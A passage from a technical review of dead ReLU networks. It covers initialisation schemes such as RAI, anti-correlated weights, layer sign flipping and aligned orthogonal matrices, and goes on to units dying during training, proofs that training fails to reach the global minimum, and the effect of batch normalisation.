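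RAI cannot prevent the loss in the first layer, because that layer still uses He initialisation. Half of the networks it initialises also start out constant on one side of zero. This may explain why its success rate among living networks is close to one half, although training can sometimes correct the problem by changing the first layer's biases.

Redrawing the weights until the network responds to inputs on both sides of zero would be stricter than only checking that the network is alive, and it would also work with RAI. The problem largely disappears in wider networks, since the weights of a ten-unit first layer all share the same sign in only one network in 512.

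### Large positive biases

Another way to keep units on is to start all biases at a large positive value. Lu and colleagues simulated He initialisation with biases of 10 and 100, for widths of 2 to 5 and depths of up to 20. Fewer networks were born dead than with zero biases or orthogonal weights, but RAI still produced by far the fewest. Orthogonal weights were only slightly better than ordinary He weights.

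A bias of 100 keeps every unit on in the first layer, but not in the second. The weighted inputs to the first layer are small compared with the bias, so every unit outputs about 100. In the second layer, a unit's pre-activation is then about 100 · (1 + w₁ + … + w_N), where the weights have variance 2/N. The sum of the weights has variance 2 at any width, so it falls below −1, turning the unit off, with probability 0.24. A bias of 10 gives almost the same probability, because the first layer's outputs and the bias shrink together. The bias has less effect in later layers, because the mean square of the pre-activations grows by at least the squared bias at each layer while the bias stays the same.

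Large biases are also a poor starting point for training. Lu and colleagues did not test this, but they mention a risk of exploding gradients. A first-layer unit with weight 1 and bias 100 also has its corner at x = −100, far outside data between −1.7 and 1.7. Almost every unit is then on for all the data or off for all of it, so the network starts as a nearly straight line with outputs that can be in the hundreds. To fit |x|, training would first have to move a corner into the range of the data.

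### Gaps in the theory

Lu and colleagues prove that under RAI

P(born dead) ≤ 1 − ∏ (1 − (1/2 − γ_ℓ)^(N_ℓ)),

where the product runs over the hidden layers, N_ℓ is the width of layer ℓ, γ₁ = 0 and every other γ_ℓ is a number above 0 and at most 1/2. With all γ_ℓ at zero, this is the bound for symmetric weights, so the bound for RAI is always smaller.

A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller probability, because the true value for He initialisation could lie below both bounds. Lu and colleagues also never compute γ. They prove that suitable values exist and that these depend on the widths and the training data. Their rule for a safe width, N = log_γ(L/δ), where γ is now a single number above 2, is circular because choosing N requires knowing γ, which depends on N.

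For width 2 and depth 10, the worked example gives a bound with actual numbers:

1. Three numbers enter each unit, the two outputs from below and the 1 for the bias. If the positive weight falls on the largest of them, the unit is off with probability at most 0.151, since the other two can be no larger than in the worked example.
2. If it falls on either of the others, the probability is at most 0.5. The average over the three picks is at most 0.384, so both units are off with probability at most 0.147.
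3. A given non-zero input therefore passes the first hidden layer with probability 0.75 and each of the other eight with probability at least 0.853. The network is born dead with probability at most 1 − 0.75 · 0.853⁸ ≈ 79%.

For single-input networks of this size, the lower bound on the probability of a dead network under He initialisation is 87%, so RAI provably produces fewer dead networks, at least in this case. The simulated value for RAI is 22%, so its upper bound is far from tight.

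The claim that RAI networks also die as they get deeper has a different problem. Lu and colleagues state that the probability of a dead start tends to 1 with depth at any fixed width, and they cite their general theorem about depth. That theorem assumes that a unit's weights and bias can all be negative at once, but RAI always makes one of them positive.

The proof in their appendix does not close the gap. It tracks the number of live units from layer to layer, and uses the condition on negative weights to show that the next layer can die whatever that number is. If some units in a layer are dead, the argument can still hold, because the next layer's positive weights might all fall on dead units and have no effect. If all units are alive, the positive weights must fall on live units, so this reasoning does not apply. The appendix that proves the RAI bound does not return to the question.

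The conclusion is nevertheless true for any finite data set, by another route:

1. The choice of σ_w keeps the expected squared outputs bounded at every depth. For any probability short of 1, there is therefore a limit B, the same for all depths, such that all outputs of a layer on the data stay below B with at least that probability.
2. If they do, the next layer dies with some fixed positive probability. It is enough that each unit's positive value falls on a weight and is very small, that its other weights are negative, and that its bias is negative enough to outweigh the positive weight times B.
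3. If the probability of being alive levelled off above zero, each new layer would still kill at least a fixed share of all networks. This cannot go on forever, so the probability must fall to zero.

The argument does not establish how fast the share of dead networks grows with depth, and the simulations suggest that it grows slowly. With RAI, 22% of networks are dead at depth 10, which corresponds to losing about 3% of the living networks per layer, compared with about 23% under He initialisation. At width 4 and depth 20, the rate for RAI is about 0.2% per layer. Lu and colleagues' diagram of the depths that keep the risk of death to at most 1% accordingly allows much deeper networks with RAI than with He initialisation at the same width.

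### Deeper networks and real data

Keeping units on does not keep the signals from different inputs apart. For two inputs, let D be the squared distance between their lists of outputs at some layer. In the next layer, the bias cancels out of the difference between a unit's two pre-activations. The chosen weight has mean square 1/2 and the others have mean square σ_w²/N, so the squared difference is on average (σ_w² + 1/2) · D/(N + 1). The ReLU cannot increase a difference. Across N units, the expected squared distance in the next layer is therefore at most

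0.861 · (N/(N + 1)) · D.

At width 10, RAI removes at least 22% of the squared distance between two signals per layer. By the last hidden layer of a network of depth 50, less than a hundred-thousandth of that distance is left on average, although the biases keep the signal from vanishing. He initialisation preserves the distance better, since the expected squared distance between two nearly equal signals stays about the same from layer to layer. Singh and Sreejith's simulations are consistent with this. Under RAI, the correlation between two signals approached 1 at every weight variance they tried, so they combined RAI with anti-correlated weights.

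A network can evidently still learn when these differences are small. Lu and colleagues trained networks on the MNIST digits with both methods, five runs each. The two were about equally accurate at depth 2 and width 1,024, where a dead start is practically impossible, but RAI reached a higher test accuracy at depth 50 and width 10. The single-input bound on dead starts under He initialisation is only about 5% at that size, so RAI's advantage probably comes from something other than avoiding dead starts, such as the steadier size of the signal.

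Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improved weight initialization for deep and narrow feedforward neural network*, tested RAI independently, with ten runs per setting. With ten units per layer, it worked on MNIST for up to 50 hidden layers but had difficulty at 100, and on Fashion-MNIST it had difficulty at 50. In networks of 40 hidden layers that alternated between 10 and 6 units, its accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch. With 120 such layers it reached 11.3% on MNIST, the same as He initialisation and no better than guessing, while ZerO, a deterministic initialisation, reached 82.9%.

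The distance calculation predicts that over 120 alternating layers, the squared distance between two signals falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its starting value. The distance itself falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. The last layer then can't distinguish two different digits, even though its units may well be active.

Two details limit what the tests by Lee and colleagues can show about RAI. First, the paper gives the standard deviation of the weights as 0.6007 without mentioning division by √N, so the networks may have started with larger weights than the algorithm prescribes. Second, the results for shallow networks are hard to explain. With a single hidden layer of 16 units, He initialisation reached only 77.2% accuracy on MNIST after 10 epochs, against 91.0% for RAI. Dead starts cannot explain the gap, because all 16 units are off for a given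 image in only one network in 65,536. With 512 units, He initialisation was slightly ahead, at 96.4% against 95.9%. With only four training images per digit, the 16-unit network did better with He initialisation after 10 epochs (20.0% against 13.7%), and the two methods were equal after 100 epochs.

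## Other initialisations that keep more units active

RAI makes units less likely to be off, but the signals from different inputs still become more alike with depth. Other proposals change the correlation between a unit's weights, the sign of a whole layer, the point where a unit switches on, or how a weight matrix acts on an input whose entries are all equal. Not all of them make units more likely to be on, and some help for other reasons.

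### Weights that almost cancel

Singh and Sreejith set out to keep the signals from different inputs apart. With independent weights, the positive average that ReLU outputs share takes up more of the signal at every layer. To remove it, they draw the N incoming weights of each unit from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix

A = (σ_w²/N) · (I − (k/(1 + k)) · J/N),

where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix of ones and k sets the strength of the correlation. If k is 0, the weights are independent. If k is positive, they are anti-correlated, so a large weight makes the unit's other weights slightly smaller on average.

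For k = 100 and 100 inputs, the correlation between two weights is only about −0.01, but the effect adds up over all pairs. The sum of a unit's weights has variance σ_w²/(1 + k), so for σ_w² = 2 its standard deviation is 0.14, compared with 1.41 for independent weights. Raising all the unit's inputs by the same amount therefore hardly changes its pre-activation.

In a wide network, the mean square q of the pre-activations then changes from layer to layer as

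q′ = (σ_w²/2) · (1 − κ) · q + σ_b², with κ = k/((1 + k)π),

where σ_b² is the variance of the biases. For k = 100, κ is 0.315. The signal stays finite as long as σ_w² is below 2/(1 − κ) = 2.92, whereas independent weights allow only values below 2. In both cases, a small difference between two signals of steady length grows only if σ_w² is above 2. Independent weights therefore cannot keep signals both finite and distinct, but anti-correlated weights can if σ_w² lies between 2 and 2.92. Singh and Sreejith call this range the chaotic phase. Their simulations, with 2,048 units per layer and a bias variance of 0.1, agreed with both boundaries.

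The boundary at 2 applies only if the biases are random, because otherwise the signal has no steady length at that variance. With zero biases, σ_w² cancels out of the correlation c between two lists of pre-activations, which becomes

c′ = (f(c) − κ)/(1 − κ),

where f is the correlation map for independent weights. Two signals at right angles then have a correlation below 0.02 after ten layers, compared with 0.87 under He initialisation. Singh and Sreejith recommend zero biases and σ_w² = 2, but at this setting the mean square shrinks by a factor of 0.685 per layer, to about 2% after ten layers. A value of 2.92 would keep the mean square constant and leave the correlation as it is.

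Anti-correlation does not keep more units active than He initialisation does. The distribution is still sign-symmetric, so under both schemes a unit is inactive for a given input with probability 0.5.

### Anti-correlated weights with one positive value

Singh and Sreejith therefore combined their method with RAI. Random asymmetric anti-correlated initialisation (RAAI) draws a unit's N weights and bias together from the anti-correlated Gaussian, with k = 100 and σ_w² of about 0.9, then replaces one of them with a positive value, as RAI does. They calculate that a unit is then off with probability 0.36, the same as under RAI.

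In simulations of RAAI, the signal's length stayed finite for σ_w² up to about 1.2, and two signals stayed distinct above about 0.9. A rough calculation explains why this range exists. A small difference between two signals survives only in the units that are on, about 64% of them. The Gaussian weights multiply the squared difference by σ_w², and the positive weight adds 1/2 to that factor. The difference therefore grows if 0.64 · (σ_w² + 1/2) is above 1, which requires σ_w² above about 1.06. Under RAI, the length diverges above 0.72, so the signals merge at every usable variance. Anti-correlation raises this limit above the threshold for keeping signals distinct.

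Singh and Sreejith compared the four starts by training "student" networks to imitate the outputs of fixed random "teacher" networks. Each student had ten layers of 100 units and trained on 100,000 examples with squared loss, using either stochastic gradient descent or Adam. There were three kinds of teacher:

- **A ReLU network of the same size as the student.** RAAI had the lowest validation loss with both optimisers. Whether RAI or anti-correlated weights came next depended on the optimiser.
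- **A single layer of ten ReLU units.** RAAI was better than the other starts or level with the best, and RAI did better than anti-correlated weights.
- **A tanh network of the same size.** RAAI was again better or level. With stochastic gradient descent, anti-correlated weights did worse than the other starts for part of the training.

The results are shown only as loss curves, without numerical values, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. They also provide little evidence about dead networks. With 100 units per layer, the probability that a whole layer is inactive for a given input is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ even under He initialisation, so the advantage of RAAI must come from something other than preventing dead layers, perhaps more distinct signals or a better start to training.

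Networks with 20 layers overfitted when initialised with anti-correlated weights alone. A smaller k prevented this but added another setting to tune, while networks initialised with RAAI did not overfit. Networks with positively correlated weights trained more slowly than those with independent weights, which fits the idea that the shared average hinders training. Adding a loss term that favoured anti-correlation during training gave no systematic benefit.

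### Flipping the sign of a layer

Rister and Rubin start with the ordinary sign-symmetric weights and then correct them using the data. They pass the data through the first layer, and if it switches off more than half of the inputs, they multiply all the layer's weights and biases by −1. They then do the same for each later layer in turn, counting only the inputs that no earlier layer has switched off. The procedure takes about as much computation as one forward pass over the data.

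A layer switches off an input only if none of its pre-activations is positive. The flip negates them, so with probability 1 at least one becomes positive and the input is revived. The flip is needed only if the layer has switched off more than half of the surviving inputs, and it then revives all of those. At least half of the surviving inputs therefore pass each layer, and at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the data passes k layers. Since the number of survivors is a whole number, at least one input always survives and the network cannot be born dead.

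For example, suppose two units have weights (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and the inputs are (1, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 1). The pre-activations are −1 and −3 for the first input, −3 and −5 for the second, and 2 and −4 for the third, so both units are off for the first two inputs. After the flip, the pre-activations are 1 and 3, 3 and 5, and −2 and 4, so every input activates at least one unit. The third input still activates a unit because one of its pre-activations was negative before the flip. The flip would turn off every unit for an input only if all of them had been on before, which is rare except in the narrowest layers.

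This is why the share of surviving inputs in Rister and Rubin's simulations was far above the guaranteed minimum. Batch normalisation also kept the networks alive, but it did not raise the share of surviving inputs above that of ordinary random weights. Rister and Rubin simulated the networks only at initialisation and did not train them.

With nine hidden layers, the method guarantees survival for only 2 of 1,024 inputs. In a network with one input and width 2, it cannot repair a first layer that outputs zero for all inputs on one side of zero, because flipping the layer makes it output zero on the other side instead.

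### Placing the corners of the units

Yeonjong Shin and George Karniadakis, two of Lu's co-authors, proposed a data-dependent initialisation in a separate paper. Rister and Rubin cite that paper and the one on RAI as the first work on whole networks that die at initialisation.

In *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, Steinwart (2019) studies where units switch on. A unit with one input x, weight a and bias b outputs φ(ax + b), which has a corner at x = −b/a. Steinwart calls the unit fully active if the corner lies between the smallest and largest inputs in the data. Otherwise, the unit is either semi-active, meaning it is on for all the data and acts as a linear function, or inactive.

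With zero biases, every corner is at x = 0. If the data lie between 0 and 1, half the units are then dead and the rest are linear, so the layer computes a straight line on the data however many units it has. A small bias changes this. For weights from a standard Gaussian, Steinwart's definitions give these probabilities:

| Starting bias | Fully active | Semi-active | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 46% | 0% | 54% |
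| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 54% | 0% |

A positive bias is better than a negative one of the same size because units whose corners lie outside the data are active on every input instead of dead. These semi-active units can still learn, and training can move their corners into the data.

For deeper networks with several inputs, Steinwart proposes an initialisation that spreads each unit's active and inactive regions more widely over the space spanned by the layer's input data.

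### Why ordinary orthogonal weights hardly help

Orthogonal initialisation has a sign-symmetric distribution, although Lu and colleagues describe it as asymmetric. Multiplying any row of an orthogonal matrix by −1 gives another orthogonal matrix, and a uniform random draw is equally likely to produce either one. For a given input, the signs of the pre-activations are therefore independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so a whole layer is off with the same probability as with independent weights.

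Orthogonal weights make a difference only when a layer receives several distinct signals. Two rows with only negative entries have a positive dot product, so a square orthogonal matrix of width 2 or more cannot have only negative entries, whereas a matrix of independent weights can. At width 2, a layer with orthogonal weights therefore cannot switch off two perpendicular non-negative signals at once, but one with independent weights does so with probability 1/16. The advantage disappears once the signals point in nearly the same direction, which explains why the share of born-dead networks in Lu and colleagues' simulations was only slightly lower with orthogonal weights than with He initialisation.

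### Orthogonal weights that preserve a uniform signal

An orthogonal start can do much better if it treats one direction specially. Lee, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Optimized Weight Initialization on the Stiefel Manifold for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, look for the weight matrix with the largest possible sum of entries among all matrices with m perpendicular rows of length 1, where m is the number of units and n ≥ m the number of inputs. The solutions all have the form

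W = UVᵀ.

U is an m × m orthogonal matrix whose first column has all entries equal to 1/√m. V has m perpendicular columns of length 1, and all entries of its first column are 1/√n. The remaining columns are random.

This form turns one uniformly positive signal into another:

1. Take an input whose entries all equal c. It is c√n times the first column of V and perpendicular to the other columns, so multiplying by Vᵀ gives the list (c√n, 0, …, 0).
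2. Multiplying this list by U gives c√n times the first column of U.
3. Every pre-activation is therefore c√(n/m), which is c itself if the layers have equal width.

For example, with three inputs and three units, the rows of W can be (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The input (1, 1, 1) gives (1, 1, 1). The input (0, 0, 3) gives (−1, 2, 2), which also sums to 3, although one unit is off.

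The pre-activations always sum to √(m/n) times the sum of the inputs. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so if at least one is positive, the pre-activations in the next layer have a positive sum and at least one unit there is active. With zero biases, no layer after the first can then output all zeros for an input unless the layer before it did. If the data are never negative, as with pixel brightnesses, the first layer also has an active unit for every nonzero input, so such a network is never born dead, whatever its depth or width. At width 2, however, the only matrices that qualify are the identity and the one that swaps the two inputs.

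In wide layers, the share of units that are on also rises with depth. If the pre-activations in the first hidden layer have mean zero, the share calculated from the formulas for a Gaussian passed through a ReLU is 50% in that layer and 75%, 85%, 90% and 93% in the next four. Under He initialisation it stays at 50% on average. But a network whose units are nearly all on for every input is nearly linear, so training has to create most of the non-linearity.

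RAAI's anti-correlated weights sum to almost zero, which removes the shared average and keeps signals distinct. In the aligned orthogonal initialisation, by contrast, the weights of each unit sum to √(n/m), which preserves the average and keeps the units active.

### Evidence for the aligned start

Lee, Kim and Choi chose this criterion after an experiment with 5,000 random orthogonal matrices. They used each matrix as the starting weights of the 64 × 64 middle layer in a ReLU network for the MNIST digits, while the other layers started from ordinary orthogonal weights. For each matrix, they trained the network 100 times on one random image of each digit and averaged the test accuracy. The correlation between this average and the sum of the matrix's entries was 0.82.

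Differences in the sum thus account for about two thirds of the variation in accuracy, but only within the range that random matrices cover. The sum for a random 64 × 64 orthogonal matrix has a standard deviation of 8, so hardly any of the 5,000 would exceed 30, whereas the optimal matrices have a sum of 64. Training also lasted only 100 steps, one per epoch, because the ten images fit into a single batch.

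The later experiments tested the optimal matrices directly, in networks with 10 to 100 hidden layers of 64 units. One competing method was the deterministic start that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2023, which multiplies an orthogonal matrix of one layer's size by the transpose of an orthogonal matrix of the next layer's size. When the layers have the same width, the two matrices are the same, so every weight matrix between hidden layers in these networks starts as the identity. The table gives mean test accuracies over 20 runs for the full data sets and 50 for the small ones.

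| Training data | Hidden layers | Aligned orthogonal | Deterministic (2023) | He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all images | 10 | 96.96% | 95.84% | 96.42% |
| MNIST, all images | 100 | 96.57% | 96.89% | 92.45% |
| Fashion-MNIST, all images | 10 | 87.78% | 87.02% | 87.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST, all images | 100 | 87.52% | 87.88% | 83.71% |
| MNIST, 1 image per class | 10 | 43.33% | 34.54% | 27.42% |
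| MNIST, 1 image per class | 100 | 37.33% | 27.43% | 12.85% |
| MNIST, 8 images per class | 100 | 67.11% | 53.19% | 14.45% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 images per class | 100 | 65.76% | 61.13% | 20.63% |

With all the training images, the aligned start loses almost no accuracy as depth increases from 10 to 100 layers, but the deterministic start is slightly ahead at 100 layers. At that depth, ordinary orthogonal weights reached only 63.15% on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 39 points between runs, and 10% on Fashion-MNIST, the level of guessing. That comparison may be unfair, because the paper does not mention the factor √2 that orthogonal weights need with ReLU.

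The aligned start uses orthogonal matrices that map a uniform signal to a uniform signal. A control experiment instead used random matrices that also do this but are not orthogonal. With these starting weights, 100-layer networks reached 95.21% accuracy on MNIST and 86.06% on Fashion-MNIST, so preserving the uniform signal provides most of the benefit and orthogonality adds about 1.4 percentage points.

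The clearest advantage is in few-shot learning, where the aligned start had the highest average accuracy for every number of images per class and every depth tested. The training settings may exaggerate this advantage. The paper lists Adam, 100 epochs and a learning rate of 0.0001 divided by the square root of the depth. If the few-shot runs used the same values, a 100-layer network with one image per class could change each weight by only about 0.001, while the starting weights are typically around 0.1. The test would then favour starts that already pass useful information to the output, and it would reveal little about how well a network can eventually train.

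The few-shot results for ZerO, another deterministic initialisation, show that the choice of first layer matters. With one image per class, its accuracy on MNIST stayed at about 9.9% at every depth. ZerO's first layer copies the first 64 of the 784 pixels, which come from the top rows of the image. Those pixels are nearly always blank in MNIST, so the network probably starts dead on so few images. On Fashion-MNIST, where clothes often reach the top of the image, its accuracy was 27% with 10 hidden layers.

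The ranking of the initialisations also depends on the activation function. With leaky ReLU and 100 layers, the aligned start reached 94.56% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.66% for the deterministic start, and its results varied much more between runs. With ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, the aligned start did best at that depth, at 97.56%.

### Narrow networks on tabular data

Lee, Kim and Choi also trained networks with 50 and 100 hidden layers on six tabular data sets of between 178 and 48,842 rows. These networks had only 4, 8 or 16 units per layer, which brings them much closer to the conditions for a dead start. The networks for the Pima data on diabetes diagnosis had four units per layer, so under He initialisation a given input has only a 4% chance of passing through 50 hidden layers. He, Glorot and ordinary orthogonal starts all ended at exactly 64.94% accuracy in every run, the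 same as a constant prediction. The aligned start reached about 76% with suitably scaled inputs, and the deterministic start reached about 77%.

Input scaling matters because the aligned start preserves the inputs' average, whatever its sign. In the experiments, every feature had a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −2, 0, 2 or 50. On the Adult data, which has 14 features and classifies people by income, the aligned start reached about 85% accuracy with a mean of 0 or 2. With a mean of −2, all its runs ended at 76.07%, the same as collapsed networks. If the features were independent and Gaussian, each of the eight units in the first layer would have a pre-activation with a mean of −2.65 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about 3% of the rows would activate at least one of them. He initialisation, which treats both signs alike, averaged about 80% with a mean of −2.

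A mean of 50 was too large for most methods, because the differences between rows are tiny compared with the shared average. On the Wine data at 50 layers, the aligned start's accuracy fell from 97.22% with a mean of 2 to 47.22% with a mean of 50. With suitable means, no method was best on all six data sets. On the one regression task, predicting diabetes progression, the aligned start had the lowest error, about 54 at 50 layers with a mean of 2. The deterministic start had an error of about 172 at every setting, the same as a random start that did not train.

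### Tests by other authors and the range of the evidence

Singh and Sreejith included RAI in their comparison, and Lee and colleagues tested it in deep, narrow networks. Besides their image experiments, Lee and colleagues used two small tabular data sets, wine quality and Iris. The networks alternated between layers of 10 and 6 units, with 120 hidden layers for wine quality and 200 for Iris. On wine quality, RAI and He initialisation both reached 40% accuracy, while ZerO reached 50% and Lee and colleagues' own initialisation 58%. On Iris, RAI and He initialisation both reached 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes, while ZerO reached 63% and Lee and colleagues' initialisation 94%.

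These figures favour the paper's own method, and baselines often receive less tuning than the proposed method. RAI's failure at such depths is still plausible, because under RAI the distance between two signals shrinks at every layer. Neither this paper nor the later one on aligned matrices tests RAAI, and the later one also omits RAI.

| Start | Networks in the experiments | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
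| Anti-correlated weights and RAAI | 10 and 20 layers, with 100 units each at depth 10 | Imitating random networks |
| Sign flipping | Random networks without training | None |
| Deterministic start (2023) | Up to 200 hidden layers, 2 to 512 units | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, two tabular sets |
| Aligned orthogonal weights | 10 to 100 hidden layers, 4 to 64 units | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, six tabular sets |

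All the trained networks in this table are fully connected and small by current standards. Lee, Kim and Choi leave convolutional networks and attention-based models to future work.

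## Dead units during training, and the effect of normalisation and skip connections

In very narrow networks, most collapses happen before the first update, but training causes more. In the runs on |x| described earlier, almost half of the He-initialised networks that started alive died during training. In wider networks, whole layers almost never die, but single units do, and the number depends on the learning rate and the architecture as well as on the starting weights.

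### How an update kills a unit

A living unit dies when an update pushes its pre-activation below zero for every input in the data. Above the first layer, a single example can cause this. Suppose the layer below outputs the list h for one example, and the unit's error signal for that example is δ. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the unit's weights by −ηδh and its bias by −ηδ. For any other example, with outputs h′, the pre-activation therefore changes by

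−ηδ(h · h′ + 1).

ReLU outputs are never negative, so h · h′ is never negative either. A step therefore raises the pre-activation for all examples or lowers it for all of them.

For example, suppose a unit has weights (0.2, 0.1) and bias 0, and its inputs on two training examples are (1, 2) and (2, 1). Its pre-activations are 0.4 and 0.5. If the error signal from the first example is 0.4, a gradient step on that example with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers them to 0.16 and 0.30. With a learning rate of 0.5, they fall to −0.8 and −0.5, and the unit is dead because both are negative.

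The number of inputs matters as much as the learning rate. With 3,000 independent inputs that average 0.5, h · h′ is about 750, so an error signal of 1 lowers every pre-activation by about 0.75 even at a learning rate of 0.001. With ten such inputs the drop is 0.0035. If the inputs averaged zero, the terms of h · h′ would mostly cancel. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) studies this offset together with the learning rate and the number of inputs. It cites Sokar and Castro (2025), who studied reinforcement-learning agents with networks four times the usual width and found a large share of the nearly inactive units in the dense layer that receives the flattened output of the convolutions. When they averaged each channel over the image instead of flattening it, that layer had far fewer inputs and fewer inactive units.

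Units that are nearly dead also learn slowly. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (Douglas and Yu, 2018) analyses a single ReLU unit with Gaussian inputs and shows that, near the solution, most components of its error shrink by a factor of 1 − ηp per step, where p is the share of examples for which the unit is on. At a learning rate of 0.1, these components fall to about a third of their size in 20 steps if p is 0.5, but take 200 steps if p is 0.05. This holds whatever the starting weights are.

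### How a dead unit can return

A dead unit gets no gradient, but it can recover if training changes its inputs. Suppose a unit has weights (0.5, −1) and bias 0, and the layer below outputs (1, 1) and (1, 2), so that the pre-activations are −0.5 and −1.5. If training changes the output (1, 1) to (3, 1), the pre-activation becomes 0.5 and the unit is on again. Recovery requires other live units in the same layer, because the layers below get their gradients through them. The dead unit must also have a positive weight or bias. The unit that died in the example above ended with weights (0, −0.3) and bias −0.2, so no output of the layer below can switch it on. The first layer's inputs are the fixed data, so a unit that dies there stays dead under plain gradient descent.

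Many units also die in sparse autoencoders, which rebuild their inputs from a hidden layer in which only a few units are on at a time. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two kinds of death. In the first kind, a unit's pre-activation is positive but never among the k largest, the only ones the network keeps. These units came back within about 200,000 steps, because the live units reduced their outputs and let the dead units into the k largest. In the second kind, the pre-activation is negative for all the data. These units recovered slowly, as the bias gradually learned the mean of the inputs, and never recovered when the experimenters froze the bias.

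*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds a penalty to the loss that acts directly on the weights, keeping the weight vectors of a layer's units at right angles. When a live unit's weight vector turns, the penalty also turns those of the dead units, which can revive some of them. This fails if every unit in the layer is dead for all inputs, because then no live unit's weights turn.

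Random noise on the weights can also revive a unit, but in the long run it may kill more units than it revives. In simulations by Portilheiro and colleagues, dead networks could revive but still came to dominate, because their weights can grow without changing the output. Halving the weight penalty multiplies the volume of weight space available to dead networks by 2^(n/2), where n is the number of weights. For the 24 weights in the simulation, this is a factor of 4,096.

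The noise in that simulation was strong compared with how much learning could lower the loss. A network that always output zero had a loss of 0.3125, and the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise, was 0.2. At equal volume, a perfect fit was therefore only about five times as likely as a zero output. If a good fit lowered the loss by many times the temperature, dead networks would take much longer to dominate.

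### Partly dead networks after training

In *An in-depth look at approximation via deep and narrow neural networks*, Joris Dommel and Sven Wegner trained small networks to approximate the squared distance from the point (1/2, 1/2), using 7,668 points in the disc of radius 1/2 around it. They trained with Adam on one example at a time. The smallest networks had one hidden layer of two units, which the paper counts as depth 1. Of ten such networks, eight ended with one dead unit and one ended with both dead. In the tenth, both units were alive, and the mean squared error was 0.0036, compared with 0.0045 for two of the others.

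Initialisation explains only part of this. The disc touches both axes, so if the biases start at zero, a unit is dead at the start only if both its weights are negative, which has probability 1/4. On average, 4.4 of ten networks would start with a dead unit, but nine ended with one, probably because units also died during training.

With eight hidden layers of two units, every unit was either dead or active for all inputs, so each network was constant or linear on the data. With five inputs and 20 hidden layers of five units, every unit in the last hidden layer was dead in most of the ten networks. By the single-input bound, a network of this shape has at most a 47% chance of starting dead, so some of these networks may have died during training. Adding a sixth unit to each layer lowered the error, but in the worst of the 20-layer networks the last hidden layer was still dead at the end of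 training.

### Proofs that training misses the global minimum

Permanent death in the first layer also has a consequence that can be proved. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, show that, as a ReLU network gets larger, the probability that training ever reaches the lowest possible squared loss on the data tends to zero. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, momentum, Adam and several other optimisers, with any learning rates. It has four conditions:

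- The inputs lie in a fixed cube and no two are equal.
- All weights and biases start as independent random values, for example Gaussian ones of any scale.
- The network cannot fit the data exactly, with a probability that tends to 1.
- The later layers are no wider than some function of the first hidden layer's width, which may grow as fast as one likes.

The proof for wide networks has two steps. First, each unit in the first hidden layer has some fixed probability of starting with a negative pre-activation on the whole cube, so a wide enough layer almost certainly contains at least three such units, and training never changes them. Second, a network that never uses these three units has a higher loss than the best network of the same shape, because the units could always be used to reduce its error. With one input, they could form the spike φ(x − c + ε) − 2φ(x − c) + φ(x − c − ε), which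 is zero except within ε of c. A narrow spike centred on a badly fitted example corrects that example without affecting the others. For networks that grow in depth at bounded width, training falls short of the best loss because a layer is dead from the start.

The gap can be very small. For example, with 50,000 examples, correcting an error of 0.1 on one of them lowers the mean squared loss by 2 × 10⁻⁷. Do and colleagues stress that training may still succeed by reaching a loss close to the minimum. The third condition also excludes networks large enough to fit their training data exactly.

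The width needed depends strongly on the number of inputs. With one input between 0 and 1 and standard Gaussian weights and biases, a unit starts inactive on the whole interval with probability 3/8, so a layer of ten contains at least three such units 79% of the time. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, the probability that a given unit starts inactive on the whole input cube is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the biases start at zero and the input cube has the origin in its interior, no unit is inactive on the whole cube, so the first step of the argument fails.

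*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) extends the argument to other losses and to any activation function that is flat on some interval. Tanh and leaky ReLU are not flat anywhere, so this argument does not cover them.

*Convergence of Adam in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that Adam reaches a global minimum from any starting point. This is consistent with the results above because one of the theorem's assumptions fails for dead networks whenever the targets vary. A region of weight space is a set of weights with the same pattern of active units, and the theorem assumes that a path on which the loss barely exceeds the global minimum connects the best points of any two regions. Those points lie on the path, so the best point of every region must be almost as good as the global minimum. In the region of dead networks, the best point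 is only a constant function.

### Normalisation

Batch normalisation usually acts just before the activation function. For each unit, it subtracts the mean of the pre-activations over the current batch, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift, which start at 1 and 0. If a unit's pre-activations for a batch of three inputs are −1, −2 and −6, the unit is off for all three. After normalisation the values are about 0.93, 0.46 and −1.39, and the unit is on for the first two. At the start of training, a unit can therefore be dead on a batch only if its pre-activations are all equal.

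This protects the network as a whole but not individual inputs. Each unit is still off for roughly half of the data, and a layer of N units is off for a given input about as often as before. In Rister and Rubin's simulations, too, the share of surviving inputs did not rise. With nine hidden layers of width 2, only about 7.5% of inputs would pass through every layer. The network responds to these inputs but gives the same output for all inputs switched off by the same layer.

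A network that has not died can still improve. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (Lu, Su and Karniadakis, 2018) tested several techniques for training deep, narrow networks. With batch normalisation, the networks escaped collapse and approximated the target with a small error. Weight normalisation failed because it stores each weight list as a length times a direction, which does not change the sign of any pre-activation. Dropout also failed, since it only adds more zeros.

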